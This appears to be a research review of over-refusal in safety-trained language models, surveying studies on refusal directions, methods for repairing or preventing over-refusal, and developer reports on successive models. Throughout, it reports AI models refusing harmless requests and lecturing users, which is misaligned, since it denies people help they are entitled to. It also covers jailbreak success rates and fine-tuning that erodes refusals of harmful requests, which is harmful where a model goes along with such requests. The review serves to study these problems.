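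These findings make lasting effects of early training plausible, but they don't predict over-refusal in particular. Refusal training usually starts after pretraining on billions or trillions of tokens, so the beginning of safety training isn't early for the network. A loss of plasticity might preserve caution by making helpfulness training less effective, but it would also make the model slower to learn unrelated skills.

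*Similar Models Learn Differently* provides a test of that last point. Lu and colleagues used RL to teach two of their copies, one pretrained last on web text and the other on safety text, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web copy reached 59.4% accuracy and the safety copy 58.7%. The web copy's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 16.9 percentage points, while the safety copy's fell by 6.1. A general loss of plasticity can't explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals, because it learned the arithmetic about as well as the web copy did.

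### Where refusal sits

If harsh training leaves a trace that causes over-refusal, an obvious place to look for it is the part of the network that represents refusal. Researchers often compute a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests have related but different directions in a model's activations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.41 at one of the middle layers (identical directions would score 1). The harmless prompts that the model refused lay close to the prompts it answered for the same task, and the over-refusal direction varied from task to task. Corrections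 tailored to a task therefore reduced over-refusal with less harm to safety than one general correction did.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including over-refusal, refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, but strengthening almost any one of them made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The effects differed mainly in how the models phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to a topic or style.

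The directions may have had similar effects partly because of the strengths used. In most of the reported tests, the altered models refused at least 90% of the harmless prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ. If harsh training strengthens the shared core, refusals of harmless prompts should rise across many topics. If it mostly changes task-specific features, a model might recover in ordinary conversation but still refuse to translate an alarming sentence, which a single over-refusal score could miss.

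The training method affects both how much a model over-refuses and the form over-refusal takes inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that included safety reasoning, and with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The table shows the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
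|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT produced the most over-refusal in all three models. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the SFT runs used 20,000, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Phrase matching may also miss refusals that follow reasoning.

SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect on refusal after SFT, while ORPO spread the effect more widely. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread the effect evenly over many components.

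How easily over-refusal could be corrected depended on the model as well as the training method. After ORPO, a small internal correction lowered Gemma's over-refusal rate from 31.2% to 20.4%, with little loss of safety and stable scores on a general knowledge test. Similar adjustments quickly damaged Llama's general knowledge, which suggests that refusal and other abilities share more of the network in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model in a single stage, so their results don't show whether these internal differences would survive later helpfulness training.

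### From training history to over-refusal

*Similar Models Learn Differently* provides the strongest evidence that a hidden effect of training history can increase over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found that the safety copy's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 13.5 percentage points less than the web copy's during the helpfulness DPO described earlier. The safety copy ended up refusing more harmless prompts than the web copy, although the two had scored alike on ordinary tests after SFT. The difference was 12.8 points when a judge model identified the refusals, so it wasn't an artefact of phrase matching.

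This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, because the same helpfulness training removed less caution from the model that had been trained on safety text. However, that text came at the end of pretraining and consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques rather than heavy penalties or blanket refusals. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Pythia-1B, the copy trained on safety text again kept more of its refusals of harmful requests, but the two copies over-refused at nearly the same rate (37.7% and 37.8%).

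Placing the safety text before the web text removed its effect on harmful requests. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. During DPO, average refusal across three sets of harmful prompts fell by about 21 percentage points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first, similar to the drop in copies that saw no safety text. Lu and colleagues don't report over-refusal for this comparison, but the result suggests that even a modest amount of later pretraining can erase the effect.

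The effect also shrank in models with more pretraining. The same amount of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when it equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining data, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. A developer adding a short safety stage to a fully pretrained model would be near the bottom of that range.

Lu and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the effect but didn't find one. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and a measurement based on the refusal direction didn't clearly distinguish them. Other internal differences haven't led to more over-refusal. In Sam and colleagues' models, for example, early safety data made harmful text slightly easier to separate from safe text, but the models didn't refuse more ordinary requests under normal sampling.

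No study has yet shown that a trace of early training inside the network causes over-refusal. To show this, researchers would have to find an internal feature that differs between two models because of their training history, create it in the less cautious model and check whether that model starts refusing more harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues showed that strengthening refusal features increases over-refusal, but they worked with finished models and didn't test whether early training had put those features there. Lu and colleagues varied the training history but couldn't identify the internal feature that differed as a result.

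## Attempts to remove over-refusal once it is present

Some released chat models lose most of their over-refusal with little additional training. One method removed three quarters of a model's over-refusal with about four minutes of training. The same method removed less than a fifth in another model. Lasting caution from early harsh training would make over-refusal hard to remove, but the published results don't show whether training history explains the difference between the two models.

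A study tests repair only if it starts with a model that already over-refuses. Many studies instead test prevention, by changing the safety training so that over-refusal never becomes severe. Prevention may be much easier than removing caution a model has already learned.

### Repairing released chat models

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, repaired two Llama 2 chat models and Google's Gemma-7B with a method called ACTOR. It computes a refusal direction $R$ at the layer that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then trains that layer and freezes the rest. If a harmless prompt produces activation $a$, training moves it towards

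$$a_{\text{target}} = a - \alpha\,\frac{R\cdot a}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The fraction measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, so prompts that look more like refused ones get a larger correction. For harmful prompts the minus sign becomes a plus, which strengthens refusal. When Dabas and colleagues moved every prompt by the same amount instead, the model began to write nonsense.

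The training data contained 100 seemingly harmful prompts, 210 ordinary ones and a public set of harmful ones. ACTOR does not need written answers to the prompts. Dabas and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which took 15 minutes, and with three methods that intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. SCANS shifts activations along a refusal direction, Surgical removes a direction linked to false refusals, and Self-CD compares the model's predictions under different system prompts.

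The table shows the average share of harmless prompts that the model refused across five test sets, and the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that it didn't refuse.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, harmless refused (%) | Llama-2-7B, harmful not refused (%) | Gemma-7B, harmless refused (%) | Gemma-7B, harmful not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 38.5 | 0.4 | 28.2 | 6.0 |
| ACTOR | 9.3 | 1.0 | 23.0 | 7.5 |
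| SFT | 18.7 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 5.8 |
| SCANS | 19.6 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 6.4 |
| Surgical | 13.6 | 0.6 | 24.4 | 9.0 |
| Self-CD | 17.4 | 4.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |

ACTOR removed 76% of the over-refusal in Llama-2-7B and 19% in Gemma-7B, while SFT removed 51% and 3%. In Llama-2-13B, ACTOR cut refusals of harmless prompts from 39.5% to 15.9%. Gemma started with the least over-refusal of the three models and kept the largest share of it, so a model's starting rate is a poor predictor of how hard its over-refusal is to remove. Harsher training could explain Gemma's resistance, but so could its design, its pretraining or settings poorly suited to it.

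Reducing over-refusal in Llama-2-7B took very little data. After training on only ten seemingly harmful prompts, the model complied with 89.7% of harmless test prompts on average, compared with 90.7% in the main experiment. Training on 25 such prompts from XSTest alone worked about as well, even though the other test sets contain different kinds of prompts. These results make it hard to call the model's over-refusal entrenched.

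Some of the improvement may come from answering requests that other developers would want a model to refuse. Dabas and colleagues note that test sets differ on what counts as harmless, citing an OR-Bench-Hard prompt about illicit trading techniques. Other gains are clearer. For example, the repaired model explained how board game players could claim to have extra fictional children, which the released Llama-2-7B had refused to do because it treated this as cheating.

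SCANS and Surgical need no training, but they are unreliable. When Dabas and colleagues computed Surgical's direction from OKTest instead of OR-Bench, Llama-2-7B's average refusal rate rose from 14% to 36%, almost as high as with no repair. SCANS made Gemma's over-refusal worse. Both methods are also weaker evidence than training about whether caution lasts. They suppress over-refusal while the model runs but don't change its weights, so the over-refusal returns when the developer switches them off.

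Fine-tuning on unrelated data might also reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o avoided refusing 96% of XSTest prompts after fine-tuning, up from 92% before. This is weak evidence because the paper describes the four-point gain as eight points and counts 500 harmless prompts in XSTest, which has 250.

### Preventing it with better training data

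Each training answer in FalseReject separates the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, answers the safe reading in detail and warns about the other. Zhang and colleagues trained five base models for three passes on a mix of 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones, then compared them with models trained on general data alone. They chose base models so that the safety training in released chat models wouldn't affect the results. Their experiment therefore tests whether the examples prevent over-refusal, not whether they remove it from models that have already been tuned.

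Adding the FalseReject examples to Llama-3-8B's training data raised the share of useful answers from 57% to 99% on FalseReject-Test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench-Hard. The OR-Bench-Hard gain is more informative, because the FalseReject test prompts were produced by the same process as the training prompts. Both scores count safe partial answers as useful, and the training data encourages such answers, so the scores don't show how often the model helped fully. The model did not become less safe on any of four sets of harmful requests.

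The general data for this comparison came from Tülu 3, which includes its own safety examples. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on reasoning examples, and those models refused too little. With reasoning data alone, Llama-3-8B gave useful answers to 98% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts but safe answers to only 17% of AdvBench requests. Adding FalseReject examples with written reasoning raised both figures to 100%. Here the FalseReject data mainly made the model safer, since there was almost no over-refusal to prevent.

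Other prevention methods change the safety examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) pairs refusal training with harmless prompts that contain the same cues as the harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives harmful examples different weights and puts refusals in longer answers that give the context for the decision. Kim and Kim also prevented over-refusal by training on reasons without stock refusals, and Lu and colleagues did so by running a contrastive stage before safety training.

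In their order-reversal experiment, Son and colleagues fine-tuned released chat models on FalseReject data, showing that the data can also reduce over-refusal that is already present. This worked well in Llama and Qwen but barely at all in Gemma, unless Gemma had first learned to decline questions it couldn't answer. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the released Gemma's over-refusal, even though FalseReject data alone barely did.

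### Reinforcement learning with competing rewards

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can also intervene in that reasoning. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that these models often decide to refuse before working out what a request means. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and found that the reasoning rarely explored how to carry out the request. When it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. They wanted a model that could explore a harmful reading, recognise it as harmful and still answer safely, because this might help it tell ambiguous requests from harmful ones.

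Their starting model was TARS-SFT-1.5B, a small reasoning model from an earlier safety project. Half of their RL prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and about a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench. The model wrote eight attempts at each prompt. For a harmful prompt, the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ received opposing rewards:

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

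$M$ is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 from a moderation system. The reasoning therefore received a higher reward for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap, while the answer received a higher reward for being safe. For a harmless prompt, the reward was the average of a general helpfulness score and a judge's score that penalised refusals.

Kim and Kumar first applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole attempt. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even for harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then skipped attempts whose answers were already as safe as possible, and the harmful reasoning declined.

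The version that worked applied each reward only to its own part of the text. GRPO compared the eight pieces of reasoning with one another and separately compared the eight answers. Training could then reward a safe answer without also rewarding the reasoning before it. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four such runs to produce their final model, SEAR-1.5B.

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930 on a measure that combines the defence rate $d$ against two jailbreak methods with the compliance rate $c$ on seemingly harmful prompts, calculated as $\sqrt{(d^2+c^2)/2}$. Two other models were trained from the same starting point on the same data. The one rewarded only for the final result scored 0.892, and the one for which the summed rewards were applied to whole attempts scored 0.910. TARS-7B, a larger model from the earlier project, scored 0.909.

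The combined score can hide over-refusal. A model with a defence rate of 1.0 and a compliance rate of 0.8 scores 0.906, slightly more than a model with 0.9 on both. Kim and Kumar also don't give the starting model's compliance rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how much over-refusal RL removed. It does show that reward design matters when the data stays the same. It is less clear whether RL would repair a model that nearly always refuses certain questions, because RL needs some helpful answers to reward.

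### Whether repair weakens all refusals

Attempts to remove over-refusal might succeed only by making a model less likely to refuse requests of any kind. One reason to expect this is that harmful prompts and prompts that only seem harmful produce similar gradients. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it had refused can, under some conditions, make it comply with harmful ones.

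Ordinary fine-tuning often accidentally weakens refusals of harmful requests, even when the data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among those of the 84 that they tracked during training, compliance typically rose by 22 points, with 9 of those points coming in the first eighth of training.

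This doesn't show that refusals of harmless requests erode at the same rate, because Cao and colleagues' judges labelled only answers to harmful requests. The models' activations give some indirect evidence. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's activations, then applied the same classifiers to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in every version. At the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side in every version where refusal had weakened, while those for ordinary harmless requests had stayed where they were.

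That second position seems to matter for over-refusal. In the original models, the classifiers there flagged between 47% and 83% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts as harmful, compared with 1% to 6% at the end of the request. If fine-tuning reduces the tendency to refuse at this position, over-refusal should fall too. The XSTest results are weak evidence for this. In versions with weakened refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell by 62% on the main test prompts but only 20% on XSTest. Safe XSTest prompts may have moved in the same direction as the unsafe ones, which would keep the gap fairly wide, but Cao and colleagues don't report how far each group moved.

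A direct comparison needs refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from the same models. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has a suitable design. It fine-tunes on maths problems with five seeds, then tests on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. But maths training rarely weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so a stronger test would use general instruction data and start with a model that has severe over-refusal.

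*Similar Models Learn Differently* offers a partial comparison. The copy that kept more of its refusals of harmful requests after helpfulness DPO also kept more of its refusals of harmless ones, although the difference on harmless requests didn't appear in Pythia-1B.

ACTOR's results on Llama-2-7B are the strongest evidence against the objection. Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 29 points, while the share of harmful AdvBench requests the model didn't refuse rose by only 0.6 points. But AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, and the released model refused nearly all of them. A general drop in the tendency to refuse could be large enough to make the model answer borderline prompts but too small to make it answer these. Jailbreaks or the unsafe XSTest prompts would be a harder test. Dabas and colleagues also found that setting $\alpha$ too high quickly made the model less safe, so keeping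 the loss of safety small depends on careful tuning.

The objection is stronger for Gemma, which started with less margin. Surgical cut its over-refusal by 3.9 points and raised harmful compliance by 3.0. Self-CD cut over-refusal by the same amount but raised harmful compliance by 6.9. ACTOR did better, cutting over-refusal by 5.3 points and raising harmful compliance by 1.5.

FalseReject reports a more demanding safety test, although its models were trained to prevent over-refusal, not to remove it. On 200 harmful prompts, an attack that adds an optimised string of text succeeded 51.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B trained on general data and 45.5% of the time when the training data included FalseReject. Other jailbreak methods also succeeded slightly less often. Teaching a model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful doesn't have to make it easier to attack.

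Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two effects during training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients from harmful examples point in a few shared directions. These gradients were also more similar to those that would teach the model to refuse a seemingly harmful prompt than to those that would teach it to answer. Their method, GOAL, finds the main shared directions and builds a matrix $P$ that picks out the part of any gradient lying along them. It then replaces the gradient $g$ from a seemingly harmful prompt and its helpful answer with

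$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

The remaining step still trains the model to answer if some of $g$ lies outside the shared directions. To a first approximation, it also barely changes how well the model fits the harmful examples, because their gradients lie mostly within those directions. GOAL adds a contrastive term that pushes the activations for the two kinds of prompt apart. Chen and colleagues report relative gains over the next best method of up to 14% in reducing over-refusal and 1.2% in safety.

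ACTOR and GOAL both keep harmful prompts in the training data and reinforce refusals of them. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no such examples, which may be why fine-tuning on it so often erodes safety. Training settings also affect safety. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) cut unsafe responses after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

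Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model lost much less safety when trained on its own answers to the questions in two public instruction datasets than when trained on the datasets' original answers. A repair for over-refusal could similarly train an over-cautious model on the helpful answers it occasionally gives.

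Fraser and colleagues also found large differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled from 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A change of a few points in a repair study with one run per method may therefore not be a real effect, and Gemma's rise of 1.5 points under ACTOR is small enough to be noise.

### Repair cost as a measure of lasting caution

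Repair cost is the amount of later training needed to bring over-refusal down to a chosen level without making the model much less safe. Let $O_n$ be the over-refusal rate after $n$ training examples, and $H_n$ the rate of compliance with harmful requests. The cost is then

$$C = \min\{\,n : O_n \le o^* \ \text{and}\ H_n \le H_0 + \epsilon\,\}$$

where $o^*$ is the target for over-refusal and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss of safety. Without the limit on $H_n$, a method that simply stopped the model from refusing would look like the cheapest repair.

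No study has compared how much training data it takes to remove over-refusal from a model with harsh early safety training and from one with mild training. Researchers would need two such models with the same base model and the same initial rate of over-refusal. They would then train copies of each on increasing amounts of the same data to reduce over-refusal.

The amounts of repair data have to start very small. Ten seemingly harmful prompts repaired Llama-2-7B almost as well as 100 did, so an experiment that began with 100 could miss a large difference in how much data the repair needs. The researchers should also try more than one repair method because, if the entrenchment argument is right, a harsh history will increase the amount needed much more under RL than under SFT.

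Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they tested how reliably they could steer refusal in the same base models after three kinds of safety training. No method produced a model that had refusals spread over many components, was safe without losing general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. But the study compared kinds of training rather than degrees of harshness, and it tested steering instead of a later training stage.

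The repair studies can't fill the gap because they start from released models whose training histories differ in many ways at once. Cao and colleagues' eight models had been trained with various combinations of SFT, DPO, RL and distillation (training on another model's outputs), and later training made all eight lose refusals of harmful requests in at least some runs. Cao and colleagues leave a controlled comparison of safety training methods to future work.

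## What developers report about their own models

Companies have changed their safety training several times since 2022, and their papers often describe how refusals changed as a result. These papers cover models as large as the ones people use, which few training experiments do. But companies usually change many things from one model to the next, so comparing successive models is a poor substitute for an experiment.

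Suppose a company's first model refuses 40% of harmless test prompts and its successor refuses 16%. Whether the drop is evidence about lasting caution depends on where the successor's training began. If the company started again from a base model that had never had the cautious training, there was no caution to remove, and the comparison tests only the new training method. If it continued from the first model's final weights, the later training acted on a cautious model.

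In the second case, the two refusal rates put a limit on persistence. Let $A$ be the first model's rate, $B$ the successor's lower rate and $C$ the rate of a control that had the same later training without the cautious stage. Then

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{B - C}{A - C} \le \frac{B}{A}$$

because the fraction is largest when $C$ is 0. With rates of 40% and 16%, at most 0.4 of the caution survived. (In the earlier invented example, where the control refused 4%, the true figure was one third.) A company could therefore provide useful evidence without running a control, by publishing both rates on the same test and stating which weights it started from. None of the companies' documents described below does all of this.

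### Early reports, 2022 to 2024

Companies have long since replaced the models in these older reports, but the reports show how developers produced over-refusal and what they changed to reduce it.

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant with RL on human comparisons, using the helpful and harmless data that Chehbouni and colleagues later examined. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that this assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the human raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

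To train the new assistant, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own harmful answers against written principles and rewrite them. They also replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. The new assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of avoiding the subject. However, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and didn't train the evasive assistant further. Their result therefore shows that different training can avoid evasiveness, but it doesn't show whether later training can remove it.

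Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta varied the amount of safety training data in *LLAMA 2*. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most a tenth of the mix. They then used a classifier to count refusals on ordinary prompts and on 210 harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet.

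False refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on the ordinary prompts (from one to eight in about 16,000) and from 15% to 27% on the prompts that looked harmful. The second increase is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the version with no safety data already refused 15% of the prompts that looked harmful, so more than half of these refusals by the version with the most safety data may have had another cause. The helpfulness data could have contained some refusals, or the classifier could have made mistakes.

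The problem is clear in the responses to individual prompts, although the average helpfulness score stayed the same as the developers added safety data. One user invited the model to play a pizza lover who considers pineapple on pizza "an abomination" and to go out for a slice. With half of the safety data, the model played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. With all of it, the model declined, objected to the word "abomination" and scored 0.04. When another user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model began its answer with a refusal once it had been trained on a quarter of the safety data.

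Every version started from the same pretrained model and was trained on helpful and safety examples together, so the experiment tests the amount of safety data, not its order. Even nine helpful examples for every safety example didn't prevent over-refusal. Few of the helpful examples probably resembled the prompts the model later refused.

Touvron and colleagues found another way safety training can cause false refusals. They had the model answer prompts under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. Using this method on harmless prompts increased false refusals. When asked "Why do people think I like fried chicken?", the model replied with a lecture about racial assumptions. The researchers therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, and only when a reward model scored the new answer higher than the original.

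OpenAI reported a much more extreme case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), where a model trained with RL refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Human safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, because only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad answer. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, and RL then trained the language model to refuse everything.

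Mu and colleagues corrected the comparisons by adding refusals as bad answers to all the harmless prompts, then trained a second model, which didn't refuse everything. They don't describe trying to repair the first model. Doing so would have severely tested the entrenchment argument, because RL has no helpful answers to reward when a model always refuses.

Their main proposal was to write the desired behaviour into the reward. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each of a list of simple statements about an answer is true, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer judges the user". The total reward is

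$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the ordinary reward model's score. Mu and colleagues chose the weights $w_i$ so that good answers would outscore worse ones by a clear margin. For a harmless prompt, a refusal lowers the total reward directly, whatever the reward model has learned from human comparisons.

The table shows how human reviewers rated the largest models. The second row is the model trained on the corrected human data.

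| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Answers without unsafe content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9 | 93.6 |
| With human safety data | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| With rule-based rewards | 3.0 | 97.3 |

The model trained on human safety data refused to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with the rules avoided most of this over-refusal but scored about three points lower on safety.

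In medium-sized models, Mu and colleagues also added the rules to two reward models that favoured over-refusal. Over-refusal fell by 16% with the reward model trained on human safety data and by 10% with the one trained on outdated safety data. The raw scores suggest that these are percentage points. In each comparison, the runs with and without the rules used the same SFT data and differed only in the reward during RL, so the reward in the last stage had a large effect.

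This still doesn't test persistence, because the rules applied from the start of RL and the model never went through a cautious RL stage that later training had to undo. Another test by Mu and colleagues suggests that an earlier stage had a lasting effect, but in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. When they left the safety examples out of SFT, the model over-refused more after RL. Those examples included ideal answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals, so they may have taught the model to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones before RL began.

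### Training on from a safety-trained model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes later training that started from a model that had already been through safety training. Cohere first taught a base model to follow instructions, then trained six copies of it on different specialities, including safety. It averaged their weights into a single model, trained six copies of that model with RL or preference methods, and averaged those too.

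Cohere then trained the averaged model further in a final stage called polishing. The model first wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one a reward model scored highest. Cohere then alternated between training on fixed preference pairs and RL on new answers until human preference ratings stopped improving.

According to Cohere, polishing improved the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully more than any other stage did. If that ability includes avoiding over-refusal, polishing, the last stage, mattered more than the safety training before it. But Cohere gives no refusal rates from before polishing, so the limit $B/A$ is impossible to calculate. Some of the safety copy's caution may also have disappeared before polishing began, because averaging meant that copy supplied only part of the final weights.

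Cohere also compared methods within the safety training and found that SFT was more efficient at making the model safer, while training on fixed preference pairs was crucial in limiting over-refusal. In the preference stage for the safety copy, Cohere therefore used preference pairs to reinforce helpfulness and an equally weighted SFT loss to reinforce safety. Preference pairs may have helped because they can push a model away from refusing as well as towards answering. Cohere doesn't give figures for its comparison of methods.

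To balance the refusals in its training data, Cohere included harmless requests for information about sensitive topics and harmless prompts that resembled unsafe requests in vocabulary and structure. It also avoided apologies in its refusals, because they are a common pattern that can distort a dataset.

Command A gave safe answers to 70.4% of risky prompts, compared with 30.2% for Command R+ Refresh, an older Cohere model. Its over-refusal rate was lower on XSTest (1.1% compared with 4.8%) but higher on Cohere's internal test (7.1% compared with 5.3%). If the internal test has 170 prompts, which would fit all its published rates, the difference is only three refusals. Cohere built that test by looking for failures in Command R+ Refresh, which should, if anything, have favoured Command A.

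Comparing these two models also can't show whether caution lasted, because Command A didn't start from the older model's weights. Cohere pretrained it separately with a new architecture.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training, the method whose reward multiplies helpfulness by safety. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. They show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

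Safe-completion training scores the finished answer, and OpenAI changed its policy on illegal behaviour to match. The old policy required a refusal whenever a request closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model can therefore describe broadly how car thieves commonly work, without giving practical instructions.

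In the controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other later training, and differed only in the safety method. The researchers also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides their safety method.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A judge model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests by a small but statistically significant amount, and on malicious requests by more than a point. It also made answers to ambiguous requests safer.

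Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They compared the models in pairs, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer.

| Model | Answers rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful than the other model in its pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90 | 53 |
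| o3 (refusal training) | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 (safe-completion training) | 90 | 56 |

None of these figures is an over-refusal rate. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where declining was correct, because the model added safety advice, relevant information or alternatives. It rose only slightly on harmless requests, where a higher score could mean less over-refusal. The study also used 620 prompts about dangerous biology, including harmless ones that seemed dangerous. Safe-completion training raised helpfulness on the whole set by about half a point with no loss of safety, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often each model refused the harmless prompts.

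Leaving unsafe answers out of the helpfulness average can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose a model gets ten ambiguous requests, refuses four and answers six in full, three of them unsafely. Without the three unsafe answers, its average is 2.3. A second model that refuses the same four requests but answers the other six fully and safely averages 2.8, even though it refuses just as often. This matters most for ambiguous requests, where the two training methods also differed in safety.

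The controlled pair is still good evidence that the form of safety training matters when its amount stays the same, as Kim and Kim found in much smaller experiments. It isn't evidence about whether over-refusal lasts, because Yuan and colleagues trained the two versions separately, rather than training one further to get the other. GPT-5 has a different architecture and different pretraining data from o3, so its behaviour doesn't show what further training would have done to o3's caution.

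### Recent Claude models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, which Anthropic left out of this test. The table compares refusal rates without a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to a model) and with the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site.

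| Model | No system prompt, refused (%) | Consumer system prompt, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Every model refused more often with the system prompt, although its weights were the same. The prompt also raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.7% to 99.5%. A company can therefore make a model more or less cautious by changing the system prompt, without any training, and a change that users notice may be unrelated to how the model was trained.

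These rates are too close to zero to reveal much lasting caution. Opus 5 refused far more often in Jordan's tests with harder prompts.

Earlier cards have the same limitation. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.08% (±0.09 percentage points) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (±0.07) for Opus 4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Figures from different cards also don't form a reliable trend, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests, which changes the scores for older models.

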